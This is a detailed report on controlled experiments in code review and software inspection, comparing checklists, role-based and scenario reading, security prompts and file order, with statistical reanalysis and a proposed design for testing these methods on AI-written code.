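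Experimenters also have to decide what counts as finding a defect. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues counted a comment if it was in the right place and could make a reader aware of the defect. Two of them independently classified the first 131 comments and reached a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experimenters also need to check apparent false alarms, because a reviewer may have found a real defect that they overlooked. Basili and colleagues revised their lists of defects over several rounds and then regraded the earlier reviews. Their graders did not know which method each reviewer had used, which is a valuable precaution when the graders also designed the method.

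### Scoring a team

A team's score is the share of defects that at least one reader finds, as in the model by Laitenberger and colleagues. If three readers each find 40% of the defects independently, the team finds 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%. If all three find the same defects, the team finds 40%, the same as one reader alone.

Perspective-based reading promises a gain here, and the NASA experiment offers a check. Basili and colleagues did not hold team meetings, but pooled the findings of three readers at a time to see what such a team would have covered. The results for the general documents in the second run were:

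| | Average reader | Three readers, if independent | Simulated teams of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 24.6% | 57% | 48% |
| Perspective-based reading | 32.1% | 69% | 62% |

The middle column applies the formula above to the average reader. The formula overstates the teams' coverage by 3 to 9 points in all four comparisons in the experiment (two runs with two kinds of document), presumably because everyone finds the easy defects. The gap is always a little smaller for teams with roles, so roles may have reduced the overlap between readers somewhat. But the formula, using individual scores alone, predicts about 12 of the 14 points by which these teams beat the others, so most of the team gain came from each reader finding more.

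Simulated teams need an unusual statistical test because each reader belongs to many possible teams, and an ordinary test would treat a dozen people as if they were hundreds. Basili and colleagues instead reassigned readers between the two groups in every possible way, 924 arrangements for 12 people, and ranked the true arrangement by the advantage it gave to perspective-based reading. A rank in the top 5% counts as evidence that the advantage is not luck. The test cannot remove the learning effect, because everyone used the new method second.

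In *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) examined how much the defects found by reviewers in different roles overlap. They assigned 30 students to the roles of user, tester and designer, ten to each, and found no significant difference in which defects the three roles detected. A simulation indicated that 30 people were enough to reveal fairly small differences. This is reasonable evidence against the claim that the roles find different defects, at least for students who have never held those jobs.

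In *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, Ciolkowski (2009) combined the available experiments on teams reading requirements documents. Teams with assigned roles were more effective than unguided teams but less effective than teams with checklists. He also found strong signs of researcher bias, so results from people who did not develop the method deserve extra weight.

### Better reviewers or more suspicious ones

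A reviewer who reports every line as faulty finds all the defects, and a reading method could make people somewhat more willing to report faults. Effectiveness combines two things that signal detection theory separates. Sensitivity is how well a person tells faulty items from correct ones, and response bias is how readily they call an item faulty.

To measure them, the experimenter gives people some functions with a defect and some without, and asks for a verdict on each. The hit rate H is the share of faulty functions that they flag, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct functions that they flag. Then:

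- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A positive c means the person is reluctant to report defects.

Suppose unguided reviewers flag 50% of faulty functions and 10% of correct ones, while reviewers with a checklist flag 70% and 30%. The checklist raised both rates by 20 points, but d′ fell from 1.28 to 1.05 and c moved from 0.64 to 0. It made reviewers more inclined to flag any function and slightly worse at telling faulty ones from correct ones. Testing only faulty functions would have made the checklist look like a clear success, so the material must include correct ones too.

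Precision also depends on the share of items that are correct. Experiments usually use material with many defects to save time. If only 1 function in 20 were faulty, precision in this example would be 21% for the unguided reviewers and 11% for those with the checklist, so nearly nine in ten reports from the checklist group would be wrong.

Ordinary code review has no natural list of correct items, because a reviewer can comment on anything. Most experiments therefore report precision or a count of false alarms, which is still much better than reporting effectiveness alone.

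### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose that 40% of unguided reviewers find a certain defect and a method would raise this to 55%. Experimenters usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and accept a 5% risk of announcing one that does not exist (the significance level). The number of reviewers needed in each group is then about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

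where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. With p₁ = 0.40 and p₂ = 0.55, n is 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170 per group and 340 in all.

Few experiments come close to this size. The checklist and focus-only groups of Braz and colleagues had between 35 and 41 people each. If about half the reviewers find a given fault, an experiment with groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit from the checklist.

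Giving each reviewer more defects to find reduces the number of reviewers needed, but less than proportionally, because someone who finds one defect is more likely to find the next. With k defects per reviewer and a correlation ρ between them, the number of reviewers needed is multiplied by [1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. If a study needs 170 reviewers per group with one defect each, using ten defects reduces that to 48 when ρ = 0.2, or 17 when ρ = 0.

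### The two-by-two experiment

Even a large experiment on human-written code leaves open whether the result applies to code from an AI system. Testing that requires four combinations of method and author. The detection rates here are invented:

| | Unguided | Reading method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written code | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| AI-written code | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

The quantity of interest is the difference between the two gains, which statisticians call an interaction. Measuring it takes many reviewers, because each gain is estimated from only half of them and the difference combines the uncertainty of both estimates. Detecting a 15-point difference takes about 340 reviewers in each of the four cells, or 1,360 in all, four times as many as the simple comparison. If the method kept half of its benefit on AI-written code, so that the gains differed by 7.5 points, the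 experiment would need over 5,000 reviewers.

A mixed design makes this more manageable. Reviewers can't unlearn a method, so each should use only one. But each can read both human-written and AI-written code, in varying order, and so serve as their own comparison. With ten defects in each kind of code and ρ = 0.2 as before, fewer than 60 reviewers might be enough to detect the 15-point difference. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that nobody is particularly good or bad at reviewing AI-written code, but it suggests that an ordinary research group could run the experiment. A focus-only control would add a third column to the table and require about 50% more reviewers.

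The experimenter also has to decide what to tell reviewers about the code. Reviewers may read AI-generated code differently because the code itself differs or because they believe an AI system wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of that belief. Its 32 practitioners reviewed four Python files written entirely by people, with some passages falsely labelled as AI-generated. The study used eight different orders so that each of these passages was labelled for some participants and unlabelled for others. An experiment on reading methods could instead leave all code unlabelled, so that only the code itself differed. Truthful labels would be closer to practice, but any difference in reading could then come from the code or from the label.

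The hardest part is probably finding comparable code. If the AI-written programs are longer or have subtler defects, those differences will affect the comparison too. People and models could write programs to the same specifications, and the experimenters could then choose pairs of similar length whose natural defects were about equally hard to find in a pilot. They would need many such pairs, because with only one, even thousands of reviewers could not show whether a difference was due to AI authorship or to some quirk of those two programs.

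## Experiments on formal inspection before AI-written code

From the early 1980s onwards, software engineers ran many experiments on reading methods, all with human-written material. These experiments are the best evidence that a procedure can change how many defects a reader finds. But many of them had no group that read without a prescribed method. Instead, they often compared one method with another, with testing, or with whatever the participants' employer already did, and the apparent benefit depends heavily on the comparison used.

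### Reading code compared with running it

Basili and Selby studied whether people find more faults by reading a program or by testing it. They recruited 32 professional programmers from NASA and one of its contractors, who averaged ten years' experience, and two separate groups of advanced students at the University of Maryland, 42 in all. Everyone used three techniques, each on a different program. The four programs ranged from 145 to 365 lines and together contained 34 faults, at least 19 of them natural.

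The readers used stepwise abstraction. They had the specification and the code but could not run anything. Functional testers had the specification and could run the program, but did not see the code. Structural testers wrote tests from the code until they had executed every statement (or nearly every one), and only then received the specification to judge the results. The average number of faults found per program was:

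| | Stepwise abstraction | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 professionals | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 29 students | 4.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 13 students | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

The professionals found 1.24 more faults per program by reading than by testing (averaging the two kinds of testing), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 1.75, even though they mainly used functional testing at work. They also found faults faster by reading, at 3.3 an hour compared with about 1.8 for either kind of testing.

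The students did not get this benefit. In the larger student group, readers and functional testers did about equally well, and in the smaller one no difference between the techniques was statistically significant. The professionals had only a four-hour tutorial while the students had a university course, so formal training probably doesn't explain why the professionals read better. Years of reading other people's code may have helped, but the professionals and students also worked in different programming languages and on partly different programs.

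Reading and testing also revealed different faults. Readers found nearly half of the interface faults, which arise where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another. Functional testers found 31% of these and structural testers 25%. Functional testers did best on control faults, which send the program down the wrong path. They found two-thirds of them, compared with 43% for readers. So careful reading can be worthwhile even for code that has passed its tests, particularly when a change affects several parts of a program.

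Two of the smaller results matter for deciding when a review is finished. The professionals believed on average that they had found 75% of the faults, but they had found about half. Readers' estimates followed their actual results fairly closely (a correlation of 0.79), while functional testers' estimates were unrelated to theirs. People who ran the programs also reported only 70% of the faults visible in the output, so finding faults by running code depends a good deal on how attentively the person examines the result.

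Everyone who read code in this experiment used a set method, and the professionals might have done just as well reading in their own way. The result therefore supports reading code, but it is only weak evidence for stepwise abstraction.

### Scenarios for requirements documents

In the best-known experiment that included unguided readers, students looked for defects in requirements specifications for control systems, written in a formal notation (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995, *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*). Some students read unguided, some had a checklist, and some had a scenario, which is a set of instructions and questions for finding one class of defect. Separate scenarios covered inconsistent data types, safety properties, and ambiguous or missing information. Reading with such scenarios is known as defect-based reading.

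According to a summary by Basili and colleagues, readers with scenarios performed about 35% better than the others. They concentrated on the class of defect their scenario covered but were no less effective at finding other defects, which is some evidence against the worry that a procedure narrows people's attention. Readers with checklists did no better than unguided readers.

The scenario and the checklist both tell readers what to look for, but only the scenario helped, which suggests that knowing what to look for isn't enough. Either the scenario's instructions made the difference, or it helped that each reader looked for one class of defect instead of all of them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and they have different consequences for a lone reviewer, who has nobody to take the other classes.

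Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with professionals, and Laitenberger and colleagues describe the outcome as similar. Two other experiments with students did not confirm the benefit. The experimenters suggested that their participants lacked knowledge of the application and "had to learn too many new things" at once. Even if they are right, the failures are relevant to practice, because a reviewer who gets a new procedure for an unfamiliar project is in much the same position. A meta-analysis of the five experiments favoured scenarios, with a combined p-value below 0.05, but the size of the effect was very uncertain.

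Scenarios may also fail to help, or even do harm. Cheng and Jeffery based their scenarios on a system's inputs, outputs, files and inquiries, and asked students to read requirements with or without the scenarios. Laitenberger and colleagues report that the students without scenarios found more defects on average. Cheng and Jeffery attributed this result to differences in experience between the groups. If they were right, the experiment is weak evidence about the scenarios, but it shows how easily differences between people can outweigh the effect of a method.

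### Perspective-based reading at NASA

Basili and colleagues ran their NASA experiment twice, with 12 developers in 1994 and 14 others in 1995 (one of whom they left out of the analysis of NASA documents). Each developer used their usual technique to read two documents, one general and one from NASA's field, flight dynamics. They also read another document of each kind in the role of user, tester or designer. The table gives the percentage of defects found by the average reader and by simulated teams of three.

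| Documents | Reader, usual | Reader, with role | Team, usual | Team, with roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 1994 | 20.6 | 24.9 | 44.3 | 52.9 |
| NASA, 1994 | 13.6 | 13.4 | 30.1 | 31.3 |
| General, 1995 | 24.6 | 32.1 | 48.2 | 62.4 |
| NASA, 1995 | 47.2 | 51.2 | 79.3 | 85.3 |

The only statistically significant gain for individual readers was the 7.5-point gain on general documents in 1995, while both team gains that year were significant. Everyone used the new method second, so practice could explain some of the gain. The reanalysis described earlier attributed the differences between individual readers to the order in which they read the documents.

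The comparison group also had some guidance. NASA's usual technique had developed over years and relied on an accumulated set of typical concerns to raise with a document's authors, something like an informal checklist. The roles might have shown a larger benefit if the comparison group had used no procedure.

Developers gained little on the documents from their own field. Several said they were tempted to fall back on their usual technique with these documents. Readers in different roles also found more of the same defects. Readers in all three roles found 8 of the 15 defects in one NASA document in 1995, but only 5 of the 23 defects that anyone with a role found in the cash-machine specification. Basili and colleagues took this overlap as one reason to think that tailoring the method more closely to NASA's documents would give better results. Some of the overlap would have occurred anyway,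 because readers found a larger share of the defects in the NASA documents, and the more each person finds, the more often they find the same ones. Still, most code review takes place on familiar projects, so the small gain on familiar documents is probably the better guide to how much the method would help there.

The largest change in the table occurred between the two runs, when detection with the usual technique on NASA documents rose from 13.6% to 47.2%. The experimenters had shortened these documents, which participants had found too long at 27 pages, added a training session for them, and moved everyone from their own desks to a classroom. Different people also took part, so we can't tell which change mattered. But no reading method in these experiments produced a gain close to 34 points. Organisations that want better reviews might do well to try smaller pieces of material and fewer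 interruptions before trying a new procedure.

People with more years of experience as a tester, designer or user did not find more defects when reading from that role's perspective, and some of the less experienced developers seemed to learn the method better. One of them said that having a perspective helped because trying to "wear all the hats" was confusing. Roles may therefore suit newer reviewers, who have fewer habits to give up.

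### Do checklists beat unguided reading?

Checklists are the easiest method to introduce, but researchers still dispute whether they help. Porter and colleagues found no benefit on requirements documents. According to Braz and colleagues, Lanubile and Visaggio found no significant difference on such documents either. Braz and colleagues also describe two student inspection experiments with different results. Oladele and Adedayo reported that undergraduates with a checklist found more issues and raised half as many false alarms as unguided readers. Akinola and Osofisan had students inspect material in a distributed setting and found no significant difference in efficiency.

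Small experiments such as these could easily miss a gain of ten points. Hatton's 2008 article, *Testing the Value of Checklists in Code Inspections*, is less open to this objection because it analysed 308 inspections. It found no evidence that checklists significantly improved them. Its result is also the closest to ordinary code review, since the participants were professional engineers and the material was code.

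One possible reason is that experienced engineers already know most of what is on a general checklist. They know that array indices can go out of range and that variables need a value before use, so they learn little from a page of such questions. Students may not know these things, which would fit the positive result with undergraduates, although other student experiments found no effect. Another possibility is that people answer the questions without doing the checks they call for, as a reader could with the boundary question about `last_page`.

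On this evidence, a general checklist probably adds little for experienced readers. A checklist based on the faults of one particular project or AI system could do better, because it might include something the reader doesn't already know. These experiments don't rule this out.

### Reading methods for code

Reviewers can compare code with a specification, but they usually have nothing earlier to compare requirements with. Results on code are therefore more relevant to AI-written programs than results on requirements, except perhaps when a pull request's description gives so little detail that the reviewer has to work out what the change should do.

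The main experiment on code took place at Bosch Telecom in 1998. Laitenberger and colleagues trained 60 professional developers in three runs of 20. Each developer used both a checklist and perspective-based reading, on different modules and in varying order. The modules came from the company's own products, with 375 to 915 lines of C and between 8 and 16 known defects each. Someone who had written the code or another very experienced developer had seeded the defects, choosing kinds that testing usually reveals but compilers and similar tools do not. The developers had no time limit.

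The researchers scored teams of two, which for perspective-based reading meant one tester and one code analyst. Average detection lay between 58% and 78%, and teams with roles did better in all three runs. The paper expresses the differences as effect sizes, but it also gives the spread of the teams' scores, and multiplying the two recovers the gain in percentage points:

| Run | Effect size, unadjusted | Standard deviation | Gain | One-sided p |
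|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.79 | 16 points | about 13 points | 0.007 |
| Second | 0.42 | 21 points | about 9 points | 0.10 |
| Third | 1.06 | 14 points | about 15 points | 0.02 |

The average gain is about 12 points, or roughly one more defect found in a module with eight. This is useful, but more modest than the headline effect size of 1.08 suggests. That figure is adjusted because the same teams used both methods. The adjustment divides the effect by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between a team's two scores, and it nearly doubled the results of the first two runs. Without it, the average effect size for the same 12-point gain is about 0.76.

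The combined p-value also needs correcting. The paper reports 0.000016, but the value should be about 0.001. Fisher's method sums −2 ln p over the runs, which gives 22.14, and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per run, or six in total. The published figure is what two degrees of freedom would give. Even with the corrected value, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

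Laitenberger and colleagues report that inspection with roles also had a significantly lower cost per defect than inspection with a checklist, even though roles give each reader more to write down. Developers still thought the checklist was easier to use.

The groups were formed around people's schedules rather than at random, but everyone used both methods, which removes much of the problem. A test for carryover found nothing, but with about ten teams in a run, it could have missed a moderate effect. The first author had helped run the NASA experiment on perspective-based reading, so this was not an independent test of the method.

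The experiment's biggest gap for this report is that no one read code without a method. Bosch's developers had only checked code informally at their desks before the training, and having 60 engineers do so for the experiment would have been too expensive. Laitenberger and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot say whether either method was better than the company's existing practice. If Hatton is right that checklists do about as well as no checklist, the 12-point gain over checklists would also be roughly the gain over unguided reading. This is only a guess, because it combines results from different engineers and different code, but it seems the best available for professionals who read code in pairs.

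The results also cover only pairs. Two readers with complementary roles could gain 12 points as a pair even if each reader individually gained less or did worse, as the earlier model of team coverage showed.

Other experiments on code do not favour roles or abstraction so clearly. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2003) compared three reading methods for object-oriented programs, in which the code for one task is often scattered over many small pieces. Readers used a checklist, wrote abstract descriptions of the code, or followed use cases through it. The checklist was the most effective overall, but the other two methods had strengths of their own, and Dunsmore and colleagues recommended a combination that includes a checklist. Their checklist was written for object-oriented code, while the one at Bosch was a general list for C, which may explain why the two experiments led to different conclusions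 about checklists.

Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite further conflicting results. In two experiments from 2004, readers who followed a scenario outperformed readers with checklists, but two others, by Lanubile and colleagues (2004) and McMeekin and colleagues (2009), did not support a benefit from explicit strategies. In the Lanubile experiment, reviewers also accepted checklists more readily than scenarios. Acceptance matters more in daily work than in an experiment, because nobody at work checks whether a reviewer has followed the steps.

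A reading method can also change which defects people find without raising the total. Thelin, Runeson and Wohlin tested usage-based reading on a software design, again comparing it with a checklist. Readers who followed the ranked use cases found the faults that mattered most to users more effectively and efficiently. This is a good result if the ranking is right, but it would be less reassuring for security faults, since attackers often use a system in ways that no use case describes.

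### A second reader

Most of these gains are smaller than the gain from adding another person. In Hatton's data, individual engineers found about 53% of the faults on average and pairs found 76%, just below the 78% expected from two people working independently at that rate. Laitenberger and colleagues cite another experiment on code, by Porter and others, in which inspections with two readers were significantly more effective than those with one, but four readers did little better than two.

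The comparison is not quite fair, because a second reader doubles the time spent reading, while a method may add little time once people have learned it. But if an organisation is worried about an important change, having a second person read it seems safer than having one person follow a procedure. An organisation can also do both, which is what perspective-based reading was meant for.

### What happens when the results are pooled

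A meta-analysis can combine experiments that disagree this much. The analyst first puts every result on a common scale, usually by dividing the difference between two methods by the standard deviation of the scores, and then tests whether the effects vary more than chance would explain. If they don't, the analyst averages them. An average of effects that vary more may not describe any real situation, so the analyst instead looks for what distinguishes the experiments with large effects from those with small ones.

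At Bosch, this test found no significant difference among the three runs (p = 0.63), which is unsurprising because they shared a company, a trainer, a design and a set of instructions. This is also weak evidence that the runs were consistent, because a test on only three runs would miss all but large differences. The pooled result therefore mainly measures how well one research group's version of the method worked in one business unit.

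Ciolkowski's 2009 aggregation, described earlier, covered different research groups, so unlike the Bosch analysis, it could examine how the result depends on the baseline and on who ran the experiment. Roles did better than unguided reading but worse than checklists. The aggregation concerned requirements documents, so it doesn't directly contradict the Bosch finding that roles did better than a checklist on code. But the Bosch study should be repeated independently, given the first author's connection to the method.

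The aggregation also fits poorly with direct comparisons of checklists and unguided reading. Neither Porter and colleagues nor Lanubile and Visaggio found any difference between the two on requirements documents, yet checklists should do clearly better if they beat roles and roles beat unguided reading. The mismatch probably arises because the comparisons come from different experiments, with different people, documents and checklists. A strong checklist in one experiment may have beaten a role that would have beaten a weak checklist in another.

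The pooled results are not a sound basis for ranking the methods. The finding that has held up best is that teams that divided the reading of requirements documents by role found more defects than unguided teams. The size of this effect is uncertain, and some of it may reflect the hopes of the people who designed the method. The evidence for individual readers is considerably weaker.

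## Experiments on reviewing code changes

The inspection experiments mostly studied teams and long documents. A pull request often has a single reviewer, who sees little more than the changed lines. Far fewer experiments cover this kind of review, and only two of those below randomly assigned professional developers to review with a checklist or without guidance. Both used human-written code.

### An ordinary checklist and a guided one

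Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues hired 70 Java developers from an outsourcing company in India, who took part during work hours. Three did not answer the background questions, which left 67. Of these, 29 reviewed without guidance, 23 used the 18-item checklist described earlier, and 15 used the guided version, in which software presents the same items for one class or method at a time.

Everyone reviewed three changes to the text editor jEdit, looking only for functional defects. The first change was small, with 31 displayed lines and three defects. The two large changes followed in random order. Large Change A had 490 lines and nine defects. Large Change B was shorter, with 233 lines and ten defects, but its code had more branches and its edits were more scattered.

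The table shows the share of defects found. The counts in brackets follow from the published percentages and group sizes.

| | Unguided | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | 7.4% (6 of 81) | 13.6% (9 of 66) | 20.0% (9 of 45) |
| Large Change A | 8.5% (20 of 234) | 7.4% (12 of 162) | 5.9% (8 of 135) |
| Large Change B | 1.2% (3 of 250) | 4.0% (8 of 200) | 2.3% (3 of 130) |
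| Overall effectiveness | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Mean total time | 51 minutes | 52 minutes | 82 minutes |

The ordinary checklist's apparent lead in the overall figures depends on the averaging method. Those figures appear to be the mean of each person's three percentages, so one defect in the small change counts as much as three in Large Change A. Pooling all the defects instead puts the two checklists nearly level, at 6.8% for the ordinary one and 6.5% for the guided one, compared with 5.1% for unguided reviewers.

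Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that the guided checklist suits small changes and the ordinary one suits complex changes, where reviewers need freedom to move around. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The checklist's advantage on Large Change B rests on eight defects found by 20 people against three found by 25. Three changes, two checklists and two outcomes (effectiveness and efficiency) gave 12 comparisons with the unguided group, and two were significant at the usual 5% level. If neither checklist had any effect and the comparisons were independent, chance would produce at least two such results about one time in eight.

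A more basic problem is that reviewers in all three groups found very few defects. For each change, the median number found was zero in every group. Scores can't fall below zero, so the experiment could barely have detected a method that made these reviewers worse. It could also barely have detected a method that helps people who already understand the code, because few of the reviewers did. On average they answered 1.45 of four questions about Large Change A correctly, and 1.37 of three about Large Change B. About 72% did not commonly review code, and 39 of the 67 had already worked at least eight hours that day (though people who had worked longer did somewhat better). The experiment therefore gives little reason to think either that checklists work or that they would fail with competent reviewers.

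Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) had already used the same code changes with 50 participants in *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance*. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* cites that experiment for the finding that people review small changes significantly better than long, complex ones. The Indian developers showed the same pattern, finding 12.5% of the defects in the small change, 7.5% in Large Change A and 2.4% in Large Change B across all groups. Size may not be the only reason, since some defects may have been harder to find than others, but these differences are larger than the overall differences between the methods. A team with unmanageable pull requests should probably split them up before it writes a checklist.

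The guided checklist also took longer. Its mean total time was 31 minutes above that of the unguided group, although a few very slow reviewers account for much of this, since the medians were 53 and 42 minutes. For efficiency, the paper's graphs and statistical tests use defects per hour. A note under its table of averages says defects per minute, which cannot be right, because the unguided group's 0.55 a minute would add up to 28 defects in 51 minutes, and there were only 22 to find. The averages for the individual changes agree with the tests if they are percentages of the defects found per minute. Converted on that basis, they give:

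| Defects found per hour | Unguided | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Large Change A | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Large Change B | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The ordinary checklist looks best throughout, though only the difference on Large Change B was statistically significant. The guided checklist gave no clear gain in speed on any change. Its users found more defects in the small change, mainly because they spent longer on it. When the researchers adjusted for review time, stress and hours worked, that advantage was no longer significant. The adjustment may understate the guided checklist's benefit, since the checklist may work by slowing people down. But simply asking reviewers to take longer might work as well.

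### Whether the checklists reduced mental load

After each review, the developers rated on a seven-point scale how demanding the task was and how much effort they put in. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues expected both checklists to lower this score, and the guided one to lower it more.

Reviewers using the ordinary checklist had a lower load on Large Change B than unguided reviewers, at 4.7 points against 5.3. The guided checklist made no significant difference to load on any change. Its extra features may have saved reviewers some searching, but they also kept them at the task longer, which is itself tiring.

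On the small change, people who reported a higher cognitive load found more defects, by about 7 percentage points for each point on the scale. There was weaker evidence of this relation on Large Change A and none on Large Change B. The result is surprising because cognitive load theory implies the opposite if reviewers are overloaded. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that novices have to put in effort to find anything at all, which fits the explanation that reading methods help by making people work actively with the code.

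However, the ratings can't establish this. A reviewer who gave up after six minutes would report little effort and find nothing, which alone could produce the correlation. The researchers had also planned to test whether checklists improve reviews by lowering load, but they had to drop that analysis because they had not established that the checklists improved reviews. For now, we shouldn't assume that a procedure improves reviews because it makes reviewing feel easier.

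### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

Braz and colleagues ran the more informative experiment, because their participants found enough vulnerabilities to compare the groups and because they included a focus-only control. Of the 150 participants, 71% reported at least three years of professional development experience. They reviewed 160 lines of Java that let users register for a web service. The code contained two vulnerabilities. If the database reported an error, the program logged the failed query, including the user's personal details and password data. The program also protected passwords with MD5, which attackers have long been able to break.

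One group's instructions did not mention security. The focus-only group received a short instruction to look for security issues. Two other groups received the same instruction plus a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions, which the researchers had cut down from a 78-item list by OWASP, a software security foundation. The other had seven, all relevant to the code under review. Both checklists included questions that could lead a reader to the two vulnerabilities.

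| Group | Found the log message | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Told to look for security issues | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Told, with 22 questions | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Told, with 7 questions | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

The instruction alone raised detection by about 40 percentage points for each vulnerability. It took little work, and the gain was far larger than any from a reading method in the inspection experiments. Neither checklist added a significant improvement.

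Braz and colleagues report that people who had the instruction, with or without a checklist, were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. That figure is a ratio of odds, which is easy to misread. The odds are the number of finds divided by the number of misses. Counting both vulnerabilities, the group without the instruction had 8 finds and 58 misses, giving odds of 0.14. The three groups with the instruction had 127 finds and 107 misses, giving odds of 1.19, between eight and nine times as high. The detection rate rose by less, from 8 in 66 (12%) to 127 in 234 (54%), or about 4.5 times. A reader who took "eight times more likely" to mean eight times the detection rate would expect the instructed reviewers to have found 97% of the vulnerabilities.

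The result for the checklists is less certain than that for the instruction. Of the 76 people in the two checklist groups, 46% found the log message and 63% found the use of MD5, compared with 46% and 61% of the focus-only group. The 95% confidence intervals for these differences extend roughly 20 points in either direction. We can therefore rule out that a checklist adds nearly as much as the instruction did, but not that it adds 10 or 15 points. Perspective-based reading at Bosch produced a gain of about 12 points, and this experiment could have missed a benefit of that size.

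The scoring method makes the null result a little more convincing. When judging whether people had found a vulnerability, the researchers looked at their checklist answers as well as their comments, so checklist users did no better even though they had an additional way to report one.

The participants' explanations suggest why. The reason reviewers without the instruction most often gave for missing the log message was that they had been concentrating on something other than security, a problem the instruction addresses. But checklist users who missed the use of MD5 mostly said they had lacked the knowledge, and one had considered the algorithm a good choice. Someone who believes that will answer yes when asked whether the encryption is strong enough. The checklist did help some people. One noticed which data went into the log only after a checklist item prompted them to look again, and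 three said it led them to search for more information about MD5. In all, 32 of the 76 considered the checklist helpful, a much more favourable result than the detection rates.

The instruction may have two drawbacks that the experiment doesn't cover. The paper gives no count of false alarms, so we can't tell how many harmless lines the instructed reviewers also reported. The researchers had also removed other problems from the code as far as they could, so the experiment couldn't test whether looking for security problems makes reviewers miss ordinary defects. On real pull requests, reviewers who are told to look for security problems every time may miss more defects of other kinds.

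Other studies also suggest that people often have relevant knowledge they don't use until something prompts them. Braz and colleagues describe research by Naiakshina and others in which 40 students wrote code to store passwords. Half were told nothing about security, and none of them stored the passwords securely. The other 20 were asked for a secure solution, and 12 of them achieved some level of security. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) examined how seeing an earlier comment about a bug affects code reviewers. According to *First Come First Served*, such a comment reminded people of kinds of bugs they did not usually look for.

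Students may get more from checklists than professionals do. Braz and colleagues cite a semi-controlled experiment by Rong and others (2012), which found evidence that a checklist helps guide students through a code review. This makes sense if students do not yet know what to look for, since a checklist then teaches as well as reminds them. Chong and others (2021) examined 1,791 checklist questions by 394 students and concluded that students can anticipate likely defects and write a reasonably good checklist. That is encouraging for teaching, but it does not show that students find more defects when they use a checklist.

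### Changing the order of reading

Spadini, Palomba and colleagues tested a simple procedure, reading the changed tests before the production code, with 93 developers who carried out more than 150 reviews. Developers who began with the tests found the same proportion of defects in the production code as the others. They found more defects in the tests but fewer maintainability problems in the production code, such as code that would be hard to change later. Reading tests first therefore seems to shift reviewers' attention rather than increase it. It could still be worthwhile when the tests matter a great deal, for instance because nobody plans to read the production code closely again.

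The order of the files may matter more, and most reviewers do not choose it deliberately. Bacchelli (2022) reports that in more than half of reviews, the reviewer started with the first file the tool showed, and that nearly 40% of moves between files went to the next file listed. Common tools sort files alphabetically, so a file's name partly determines when someone reads it.

*First Come First Served* tested whether a file's position in a review affects the defects people find. 106 participants reviewed a change with five files of similar length. The researchers put one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants. One defect concerned a discount for customers at membership levels 2 to 4. The code checked for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 didn't get the discount. The other was a missing `break` statement, which made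 the program add a second shipping charge to orders from the UK.

| Defect | Found when first | Found when last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount at level 2 | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Moving the discount defect from the first file to the last lowered detection by 25 points. The 9-point drop for the missing `break` was not statistically significant, but a comparison between groups of this size could easily miss a real difference that small, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. On average, the first file was on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. People seemed largely unaware of the effect, and 73% said position had not influenced whether they found the discount defect.

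Here too, the published summary uses odds. The odds of finding the discount defect were 64% lower when it came last, but the detection rate was 41% lower. Later papers have confused the two measures. *Does Order Matter?* reports that reviewers were 64% more likely to detect bugs in the first file. It also applies this result to bugs in general, although the effect was significant for only one of the two defects.

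Evidence from real projects supports the same conclusion but is much weaker. *Does Order Matter?* analysed 330,343 pull requests with several files each. The researchers counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug-fixing commit that touched the file. By this measure, the share of files with missed bugs rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth position. The average position of files with and without missed bugs differed by 0.044 standard deviations, which is tiny. The measure is crude. It counts more than half of all files as faulty, and many of the later fixes may have been unrelated to the earlier review. Because alphabetical order isn't random, files late in the alphabet may also contain different kinds of code.

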